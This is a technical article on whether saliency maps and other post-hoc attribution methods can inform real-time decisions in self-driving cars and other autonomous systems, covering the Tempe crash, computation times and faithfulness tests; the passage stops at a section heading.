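# Can saliency heat maps and other post-hoc explanations support real-time decisions by autonomous systems?

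## Post-hoc explanations and what a real-time decision demands of them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate procedure computes afterwards, without changing the model. For images, the best-known kind is a heat map, which overlays colour on the regions of the image that mattered most to the output. Engineers mostly use these maps offline, to look for faults in a trained model. Some researchers also want explanations to improve what a car, robot or software agent does in real time.

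A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what that would involve. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then its braking system could not prevent the crash, and the design left it to the human operator to act. She was looking down at her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

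Suppose the car had also computed a heat map of every camera frame. A good map would have correctly highlighted the woman and her bicycle, because the system had detected her. But it would not have shown two faults that IEEE Spectrum reported in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. The software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk, and each time it changed the woman's label, it treated her as a new object and lost her earlier track. It is also hard to say who would have used the map. The operator was not watching the road, and the braking software would have needed a rule for turning highlighted pixels into a command.

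### Terms

An agent's policy is the function that turns its observations into actions. A self-driving car runs its policy in a control loop, in which it senses, computes an action, carries it out and senses again, many times a second. The time budget is the time between an observation and the last moment when an action can still matter. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, counts sensing, inference, communication and actuation against this budget, and looks at the slowest one per cent of loops instead of the average. In its hypothetical example, a warehouse robot has a limit of 100 milliseconds. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025), a preprint from a small company, gives roughly the same figure for a car that must avoid a collision. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels two metres in that time.

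An attribution map assigns each input feature a score for how much it mattered to one output. When drawn over an image, it is called a saliency map or heat map. A post-hoc map is computed after the model's output, so it can in principle arrive before the brakes engage. A model produces a built-in explanation as part of computing its decision. Examples are attention weights (the weights by which a network mixes parts of its input) and stated reasons. Runtime use means use while the system is operating, and offline use means use afterwards, on recorded data, with no deadline.

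Much of the dispute is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. They point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested by deliberately changing the input. If a saliency map is faithful, erasing the regions it scores highest should change the output, and erasing the regions it scores lowest should not. Such tests are proxies, and different proxies can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

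### Where, and not why

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a now-standard example, a photograph of an animal shown with two saliency maps. One map marks the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other marks the evidence that it is a transverse flute, but the two look essentially the same. Rudin explains that saliency maps tend to highlight edges, and a photograph has the same edges whichever label the map is meant to explain. Researchers who demonstrate a saliency method usually print only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

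One figure shows what a map leaves out even when it is accurate, though not how often this happens. In a car, the maps for "brake" and "carry on" may both highlight the shape in the road. A person looking at either map can see that the shape mattered, but not whether the network took it for a pedestrian or a plastic bag. Saliency maps have a further gap for agents that act over time. They cover only the current state and omit the agent's plan and goal, as *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. The missing information in Tempe was similar, a history that the software had discarded.

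### The sceptical argument

The case against using post-hoc maps in real time runs as follows.

1. An explanation supports a decision only if receiving it could change that decision.
2. To change the decision it must (a) arrive within the time budget, (b) be faithful to the model, (c) reach a person or program able to act on it, and (d) add information which that reader lacks.
3. Post-hoc maps, in real-time use, fail at least one of these conditions.
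4. So post-hoc maps do not support real-time decisions.

The first premise is close to a definition, and it concerns only the decision being made. An explanation that fails its test can still be useful in a court case or a redesign. The third premise is empirical and broad. A sceptic has to show that every use fails at least one of the four conditions, so a defender can refute the premise with a single use that meets all four at once.

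Timing is a matter of engineering as long as a program receives the map. In a driving simulation that supplied a new frame every 0.05 seconds, *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) reports 0.97 seconds for one kind of map and 0.0021 seconds for another, so the choice of method can decide the matter. A human reader adds a term to the sum that faster chips do not shorten:

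$$T_{\text{sense}} + T_{\text{policy}} + T_{\text{map}} + T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{act}} \le T_{\text{budget}}$$

If the Tempe car had warned its operator when its system predicted an imminent collision, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to read the warning and act. A warning at first detection would have left 5.6 seconds, but the system had not yet predicted a collision.

Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model itself unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg agree that no explanation will be perfectly faithful but draw a milder conclusion. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

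They also supply, perhaps unintentionally, an objection to condition (b). A heat map over text could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Such a map would be wholly unfaithful, yet its user would do better, because highlighted punctuation would indicate an error. So an explanation can help without being faithful, but only as an alarm. The procedure that draws such maps must already track the model's errors, so an engineer would do better to use that signal directly and drop the heat map. A reader who relies on the map's content, for example to check the object it marks, still needs it to be faithful.

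Whether an explanation has a reader who can act on it depends on how people design and staff the system. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this changes with the level of automation. At level 3, a driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, no driver has to stay in the loop. As cars become more autonomous, a person is less likely to be able to use a real-time explanation. Whether explanations can support real-time decisions then depends more on machines, namely a runtime monitor (a program that watches the system in operation) and a fallback (a simpler and safer behaviour, such as braking to a stop).

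Condition (d), on new information, is the least obvious of the four. Write $I$ for what the reader already has, $e$ for the explanation, $a$ for an action and $U$ for how well things turn out. For an ideal reader the explanation is worth

$$V(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, I, e]\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, I]\big]$$

This is zero whenever the reader could have computed $e$ from $I$. An attribution map is computed from the model and its input, so in principle a program with both, and with unlimited time, gains nothing from it. Real monitors and people have limited time, and a map may show them something they would not have worked out for themselves. Testing whether it does means comparing how well the reader predicts failures with and without the map. People, unlike the ideal reader, can also do worse with an explanation than without one.

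Patapati and colleagues are sceptical of post-hoc explanations for driving and recommend built-in ones, where the network produces the action and a verbal reason in the same pass. They say that this eliminates any mismatch between the two, but a shared pass does not guarantee that the reason matches the action. In their own system, one output sets steering and speed while another provides the starting point for a short text. The training loss they report has terms for the driving commands, smoothness and collisions, but none that ties the text to the action. As Jacovi and Goldberg warn, "inherently interpretable" is a claim that researchers should test exactly as they would test a post-hoc method.

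### The case for explaining in real time

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue the other side: the people in the car need explanations during the drive, in time to notice a malfunction and step in, because driving decisions are safety-critical and follow one another quickly. Their best example builds on an experiment in which researchers at the security firm McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35-mph sign, and a Tesla Model S displayed 85 and accelerated. If the dashboard had shown "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a passenger might have understood the mistake and pressed an emergency stop.

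This case could well meet all four conditions. The passenger has a few seconds, the message matches what the car computed, there is a button, and acceleration alone would not have revealed the cause. But the useful explanation is the label the car assigned to the sign. A heat map would presumably have highlighted the sign whether or not the car had read it correctly. Atakishiyev and colleagues also reason through the example without testing it on passengers.

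They want explanations for more than safety during the drive, and list five uses: to let people take control, to find faults afterwards, to defend against attacks, to adapt the system to rare situations, and to show compliance with regulations. Of these, only taking control plainly has to happen in real time. Trust is a further aim, and there is better evidence that explanations help with it. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car voice agent should speak, cites work in which explaining why a vehicle acts improved understanding and trust compared with only describing the action. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) found a gap between how safe the system is and how safe its riders feel, and proposes using explanations to bridge it. Feeling safer does not in itself make a rider safer, but trust does affect safety when it changes what a person does. An explanation might,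 for instance, keep a backup driver alert to a system that deserves suspicion, but it has to be correct to do so.

Post-hoc explanations can be wrong, as Atakishiyev and colleagues found when they showed six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long, to Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about video. When asked why a car was turning left, though it was turning right, the model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. When a car drove through a red light, the model explained that the light had turned green. They rank this combination of a wrong action and a wrong explanation as the worst, whereas a correct explanation of a wrong action exposes the fault. The clips were hand-picked and the model is now old, so the errors give no failure rate for current systems. A newer model alone would not fix another weakness in the set-up, which is that Video-LLaVA saw the video but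 not the policy that drove the car. Even its correct answers were therefore plausible accounts of the scene, with nothing to ensure that they were faithful to the policy's decisions.

### Who reads the explanation, and when

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different readers in mind. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, sort explanations by who needs them, why, what kind and when. Users want something short, designers want to find the model's limits, and courts, regulators and insurers want exhaustive detail after the event. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds other autonomous systems to the possible audience. For decisions, three readers and three moments cover most cases.

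| Reader | Before the action takes effect | Shortly after it | Long after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Normally absent | Normally absent | Changes the training data, the inputs or the design |
| Operator or passenger | Takes over or presses stop, if there is time | Watches more closely, or stops the trip | Decides whether to trust the system again |
| Machine | A monitor triggers a fallback | Lowers the speed for the next stretch of road | Sorts recordings for engineers to examine |

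Investigators and regulators are grouped with the engineer here because they also read slowly and from records. The sceptical argument is strongest for the left-hand column, but even there the time available varies. Atakishiyev and colleagues allow milliseconds for a sudden obstacle, seconds for a pedestrian or stop sign the car has detected, and up to minutes for a choice of route.

The right-hand column has no real deadline, but an explanation must still add something to the other records. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl with no witnesses, and suggest that only a log of actions paired with explanations could establish what happened. The Tempe investigation established much without such explanations. Investigators used recorded detections, labels, vehicle data and video to time the first detection and the operator's last-moment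 steering. These records also supported a finding of cause that no heat map of the road would have contained. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the distracted operator and, as an underlying factor, Uber's inadequate safety culture.

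## How attribution maps are computed and how long they take

How long a map takes to compute depends mostly on how many times the method runs the model. A forward pass runs the network once, from input to output. A backward pass works back from the output to compute its gradient, the rate at which the output would change if each input changed slightly. The two usually take similar amounts of time, so the number of passes gives a rough estimate of the delay. Gradient methods need between one and a few hundred passes. Perturbation methods, which alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, often need a thousand or more.

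### Gradients

The simplest map uses the gradient itself. For an output $F$ and an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

In an image, the features are pixel values. One forward and one backward pass compute the scores for all of them, so a large image needs no more passes than a small one. Some versions multiply the gradient by the feature's value, by analogy with a linear model, where a feature contributes exactly its coefficient times its value.

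Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the gradient can go wrong with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x) = \min(1, x)$$

The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ shows how a gradient can miss an input that matters. ReLU is a standard network unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so $f$ rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. Changing $x$ from a baseline of 0, meaning the feature is absent, to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The whole change is due to $x$, since it is the only input, but the slope at $x = 2$ is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ a score of 0. The same could happen in a driving network. Once its output for "pedestrian" has levelled off near the maximum, slightly changing the pedestrian's pixels has almost no effect on that output, so those pixels get low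 scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require what they call sensitivity: if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, meets this requirement by adding up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

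In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages one half, and multiplying by the distance gives

$$\text{IG}(2) = (2 - 0) \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0\right) = 1$$

This score equals the whole change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

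In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 points. With too few, the answer can be wrong. If the software takes five evenly spaced points in the example, at 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8, and treats the corner at 1 as flat, it finds a slope of 1 at only two of them and returns 0.8. The error is detectable because completeness requires a total of 1. The other three points took as much computation as the first two but added nothing to the total. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) discusses this waste, known as saturation, and proposes concentrating the computation where the model makes its decision.

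The scores also depend on the baseline, which for images is usually all black. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ then gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network relies on it, so the map can understate the importance of a dark figure on a road at night.

Integrated Gradients also has some theoretical support. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that a straight line is the only path from the baseline to the input that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists several later proofs that also single out Integrated Gradients, but notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs therefore support the method within its class, but they do not show that an engineer should choose that class.

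### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) works at the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of at the pixels. Each filter $k$ in that layer produces a small grid, $A^k$, that records where in the image the filter found its pattern. For an output $y^c$, such as the score for "dog", Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

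$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The method needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the last convolutional layer, so it can take even less computation than the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, however. If the last layer has an 8 by 8 grid, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 128 pixels wide, and a distant pedestrian may fill only part of one block. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that Grad-CAM also fails the sensitivity test, because it too relies on the gradient at a single point. The same paper notes that Integrated Gradients works on the network's inputs and may miss features that the hidden layers capture.

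### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods treat the model as a black box. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch of the image and measures how much the output changes. A gentler version blurs the patch. For a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability to each action in a state $s$, the score of location $i$ is

$$M_i = D_{KL}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(m(s, i))\big)$$

where $m(s, i)$ is the state with a blur centred on $i$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A high score means that blurring this spot would change what the agent is likely to do. Because the change is large, flat stretches cause less trouble than they do for gradients. In the worked example, replacing 2 with 0 changes the output by 1, which is the right answer. But every location needs its own forward pass, and an image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 locations.

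RISE hides many regions at once, using $N$ random masks. Each mask $m_j$ has a value of 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it does not:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{j=1}^{N} F(x \odot m_j)\, m_{j,i}$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies each image pixel by the corresponding mask value, and $p$ is the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. A pixel scores highly if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. Each mask requires one pass.

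LIME fits a simple linear model, $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$, to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and uses the weights $w_i$ as scores. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, so the scores depend on how "close" is defined. In the worked example, if all the copies lie between 1.5 and 2.5, the output is always 1, so the fitted slope is 0, the same wrong score that the gradient gives. If the copies extend down to 0, the slope is positive.

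Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the features in the set $S$. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average amount by which adding it changes the output:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

An exact calculation of Shapley values has to include all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a census dataset with 12 features (4,096 subsets) and a bankruptcy dataset with 96 (about $8 \times 10^{28}$ subsets). The usual shortcut, KernelSHAP, samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs.

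These methods can disagree even when each is computed exactly. Suppose a car drives at the lower of two speeds, one allowed by the road sign ($x_1 = 1$) and one allowed by the gap ahead ($x_2 = 3$), with a baseline of 0 for both. Its speed is $\min(x_1, x_2) = 1$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the sign, because only the sign limits the speed. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the car needs both numbers above zero to move. Sundararajan and colleagues, who analyze the same function, call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Occlusion gives each input a score of 1, because setting either to zero stops the car. An engineer who wants to know which limit to raise would choose Integrated Gradients, and one who wants to know which sensor failures would stop the car would choose occlusion.

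| Method | Score of $x$ in $\min(1, x)$ at 2 | Scores in $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 and 0 | 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| Grad-CAM | Needs a convolutional layer | Needs a convolutional layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |
| Occlusion or blur | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 forward per location |
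| RISE, hiding half the features on average | 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 forward per mask, often 1,000 or more |
| LIME | Depends on the samples | Depends on the samples | 1 forward per sample |
| Shapley values | 1 | ½ and ½ | $2^d$ forward if exact |

### From passes to metres

If the passes run one after another, the delay is the number of passes multiplied by the time each one takes. Running many altered images in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) can shorten the delay, up to the GPU's capacity.

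In *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, Xing and colleagues trained a policy to drive on a motorway in the CARLA simulator from 128-by-128-pixel camera images. The 0.97-second maps mentioned earlier were blur maps, and the 0.0021-second maps were plain gradients, computed about 460 times faster on the same GPU. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 29 metres before the blur map is ready and about 6 centimetres before the gradient map is. The camera delivers 19 more frames during the wait for the blur map, and none of them gets a map. By the time the blur map appeared, the other vehicles had moved away from the areas it highlighted.

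The gradient maps were ready in time but were hard to use because they highlighted roughly the same region in the centre of the image whatever the traffic was doing. This is probably because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a single pixel, whereas a blur removes detail across a whole patch, which comes closer to showing what the agent would do if the object were missing. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the gradient small for irrelevant pixels, and, as the worked example showed, it can be zero for relevant ones.

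Xing and colleagues measured the difference in a simpler game, in which a red agent in a small room has to fetch a green object and ignore a blue and a yellow one. They assumed the agent and the green object were important and the empty floor was not, and checked how well each map separated the important parts from the floor over 10,000 states. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, the blur map scored 0.989, Integrated Gradients 0.900, the plain gradient 0.840 and Grad-CAM 0.686.

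Guided backpropagation is an exception to the pattern of fast but noisy maps. This variant of the gradient discards negative signals on the way back through the network. It also needs only one backward pass, but it scored 0.993, as good as a slow method by this measure. However, the measure rewards maps that mark what a person would expect, so it reflects plausibility more than faithfulness, which needs separate tests. Sundararajan and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation violates sensitivity.

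### Retraining the policy

Xing and colleagues wanted the speed of gradient maps and the clarity of blur maps, so they changed the policy. They first computed blur maps offline for a sample of the states that the original policy encountered, 2,500 of them in the driving task. At 0.97 seconds each, that takes about 40 minutes. They then trained a new policy from scratch to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M^{\text{blur}}_i \le \lambda\big]\, M^{\text{grad}}_i\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})\big]$$

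The first term penalises the new policy for large gradients at pixels that scored at most $\lambda = 0.1$, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the old policy's blur map. The second term keeps the new policy's actions close to the old policy's, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The new policy performed about as well as the old one, and its gradient maps were just as quick to compute. In the fetching game, the maps scored 0.997 and put no weight on the empty floor. The new policy was also harder to mislead with adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors.

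This method requires somebody to retrain the policy and check it again before it drives. It is also not strictly post-hoc, since it changes the model in order to explain it. The penalty pushes gradients towards zero, but an input can matter a great deal even where its gradient is zero, as with $\min(1, x)$ at $x = 2$. In principle, a policy could therefore satisfy the penalty by having gradients near zero around the states it saw in training while still depending on the penalised pixels. Blur maps of the retrained policy would help to rule this out, but the ones Xing and colleagues show for comparison are of the original policy.

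### Moving a map from frame to frame

Consecutive video frames look much alike, so a system can reuse an old map instead of computing a new one. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) presents a tool called IncX that does this. IncX explains the output of object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around cars, people and signs.

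1. On the first frame, a version of RISE for object detectors, called D-RISE, computes a full map using 1,000 random masks.
2. On the next frame, the detector runs as usual and a tracker matches each new box to an old one.
3. IncX measures how far the box has moved and how much it has grown or shrunk, and moves and scales the old map to match.
4. It then searches for a small set of pixels that is enough for the detection. It hides all pixels below some score, runs the detector on what remains, and adjusts the cut-off until it has a small region in which the detector still finds the object.

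If $p_t$ is the map at time $t$, scaled so that its values add up to 1, the third step is

$$p_{t+1}(q) = p_t\big(S^{-1}(T^{-1}(q))\big)$$

where $q$ is a position in the new frame, $S$ is the change of size and $T$ is the movement.

The third step does not test which pixels matter in the new frame. If the detector recognised a car by its wheels in the first frame and by its tail lights in the tenth, the moved map would still highlight the wheels. The fourth step partly checks the moved map by running the detector on the current pixels. Calderón-Peña and colleagues prove that their formula is correct if the object does not rotate, change shape, leave the frame or pass behind something else, and if the map moves with the box. A car driving straight ahead roughly meets these conditions, but a turning car or a walking pedestrian does not.

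The maps from IncX were mostly similar to those D-RISE computed from scratch, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 across three detectors and four driving datasets. The two methods agreed less on the small sets of sufficient pixels. In the worst case, only a third of the pixels that appeared in at least one set appeared in both.

It is harder to tell how fast IncX is. On an A100, a GPU for data centres, D-RISE took 40 to 277 seconds and IncX took 1.06 to 38.84 seconds. Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of two orders of magnitude, but IncX was more than 100 times faster in only one of their twelve comparisons, and 6 to 60 times faster in the others. It is also unclear whether each time covers one frame or a whole video. If 1.06 seconds covers one frame, the map arrives more than a second late, but if it covers a video of 100 frames, IncX needs about 11 milliseconds per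 frame and easily keeps up with the camera.

The D-RISE times suggest that the reported times are for one frame. With Faster R-CNN, one of the three detectors, D-RISE took 171 seconds on the dataset where IncX took 1.06 seconds. If 171 seconds were the total for 100 frames with 1,000 masks each, the detector would have run 100,000 times at under 2 milliseconds a run, which seems too fast for it. The claim that IncX works in real time therefore needs clearer evidence.

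### Learned explainers

Another way to save time is to train a second network that outputs the map directly. FastSHAP does this for Shapley values. Computing the true values for a large training set would take too long, so Jethani and colleagues found a way to train without them. At each step they pick an input $x$, a class $y$ and a random subset $S$ of the features, and train the explainer, whose parameters are $\theta$, to minimise

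$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x, y; \theta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The scores of the features in $S$ should add up to roughly the change in the model's output that revealing them causes. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible explainer returns the exact Shapley values if the subsets have the right probabilities, the scores always add up to the correct total, and there is enough data and a flexible enough network.

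Once trained, FastSHAP computes each explanation in one forward pass. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 runs of the model to match its accuracy. Jethani and colleagues report that FastSHAP also beat Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on images, in tests that include or exclude the pixels a map ranks highest.

Most models cannot accept an input with features missing. By default, FastSHAP handles this by training an additional network, called a surrogate, to reproduce the model's outputs from partly hidden inputs. The network that produces the map therefore learns to explain the surrogate, which has learned to imitate the model. Calderón-Peña and colleagues object that such an explainer would itself need explaining.

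The accuracy guarantee covers only data like the training data, which is a more practical worry for a car. The explainer could be badly wrong without any warning in unusual scenes, where a driving system most needs help. Jethani and colleagues adjust the scores to add up to the correct total, and prove that this brings the scores closer to their true values. But the adjustment gives even a bad map the right total, so checking the total can no longer expose an error as it did in the five-point example above.

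### Adding up the delays

The time for the map is only part of the delay. Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, add explanations to software that controls a mobile phone network, and write the total as

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{inf}} + T_{\text{xai}} + T_{\text{comm}}$$

The total time consists of the time to run the model, compute the explanation and pass data between programs. The model predicts how fast a phone mounted on a mobile robot will download data, using five recent measurements of the network. Control loops in such a network take 10 to 100 milliseconds.

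| Explanation | Time for the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.3 ms |
| Attention weights | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms |
| Attention weights and Integrated Gradients with 5 points | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms |
| Estimated Shapley values with 16 samples | About 15 ms | About 20.4 ms |

Every method except Shapley values fit into the shortest loop. Basaran and Dressler timed Shapley values separately and did not run them in the live system. They also tested how well a simple model based on each explanation predicted the real model's outputs for nearby inputs, and Integrated Gradients did best. They rank attention last in this test, but in their head-to-head comparison, Integrated Gradients beat Shapley values by a wider margin than it beat attention.

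These times would be hard to match in a driving system. The radio model has five kinds of input, while a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. Integrated Gradients does not need more passes for a larger input, but each pass through a larger network takes longer. The times are also averages over 100 runs, whereas a safety case depends on the slowest runs. Basaran and Dressler used an A100, as did Calderón-Peña and colleagues, and Xing and colleagues used a powerful desktop GPU. Explanations would probably take longer on a small robot, where one embedded computer also has to handle perception and control.

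### Acting first and explaining afterwards

A system can also act before the explanation is ready. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) proposes this for a gateway that protects connected devices, such as cameras and thermostats, from network attacks. A model gives each stream of traffic a risk score. If the score is high enough, a controller takes a cautious, temporary action, such as limiting how much a device can send. Meanwhile, another program computes the explanation. An administrator can then use the explanation to help decide whether to confirm, narrow, extend or reverse the action. If nobody does anything, the action expires.

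In Tolay's example, the gateway slows a camera's traffic. The administrator then sees an explanation that the camera was suddenly opening many more connections than usual, to many more destinations, and kept retrying them. An administrator who knows the camera just had a software update might lift the limit.

This changes the time budget. The explanation no longer has to arrive before the first action, only while the temporary action is in force:

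$$T_{\text{map}} + T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{revise}} \le T_{\text{hold}}$$

A car that slows down for three seconds when something looks wrong could wait for a blur map that takes 0.97 seconds to compute, if a program reads the map. The map could then affect whether the car speeds up again, but not the decision to slow down.

The approach works only if the first action does little harm and can be undone. Slowing down gently on a clear road usually qualifies, but swerving or braking hard in front of a lorry does not. Tolay makes a similar distinction for critical devices such as hospital monitors, where the most disruptive actions would normally need higher confidence, a narrower scope or a person's approval. Attackers could set off so many alarms that the explanations fall behind, so the gateway would explain only selected events. The design is still a proposal, and Tolay has not measured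 how long the explanations would take but asks that future tests time them separately from the response.

When a program uses the maps, the first condition, speed, can usually be met, though with trade-offs. The plain gradient has been fast enough since at least 2022, but its maps are noisy. Cleaner maps at similar speed require a retrained policy, objects that move in simple ways, or scenes like those in the training data.

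## Tests of whether maps show the features a model uses

A saliency map can be produced in time for a decision and still be wrong about which features the model uses. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays supplied by a general hospital and a cancer centre. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, which prints a time stamp in the corner of its images, so the network can score well just by detecting the stamp. If it does, a map that highlighted the tumour would convince a doctor but misrepresent the network, because a faithful map would highlight the stamp.

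Researchers therefore test maps against the model instead of human judgement. The weakest tests check only whether a map depends on the model at all, while the strongest use models whose workings they already know.

### Sanity checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a network's saliency maps should, at minimum, change when its learned weights are replaced with random numbers. An edge detector cannot meet this requirement because it uses only the image. Yet its output looked very much like some saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained to label photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection.

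Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 one block at a time, starting from the output layer, until the whole network was random after 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original. They did the same with two small networks that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and pictures of clothing.

The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which scored 0.993 for plausibility in the fetching game, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed for the same reason.

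Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input both had mixed results. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several of the model's blocks were randomized. But the signs of the scores, which separate evidence for the label from evidence against it, stopped matching the original almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. Black pixels therefore always score zero, so a digit on a black background keeps its shape whatever the weights are.

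In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM again gave different maps from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could easily have taken such a map for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing general.

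A very small network shows where the edges come from. It applies one 3-by-3 filter $w$ across the image, passes the results through ReLU and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region all nine values of $a$ are the same, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. At an edge some are 1 and some are 0, so the gradient changes. This holds for any filter, including a random one.

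Passing a sanity check is a minimum requirement for a saliency map. If a car's map would look the same for a network with random weights, neither a driver nor a monitor can use it to tell that the network has misread the scene.

### Objections to the sanity checks

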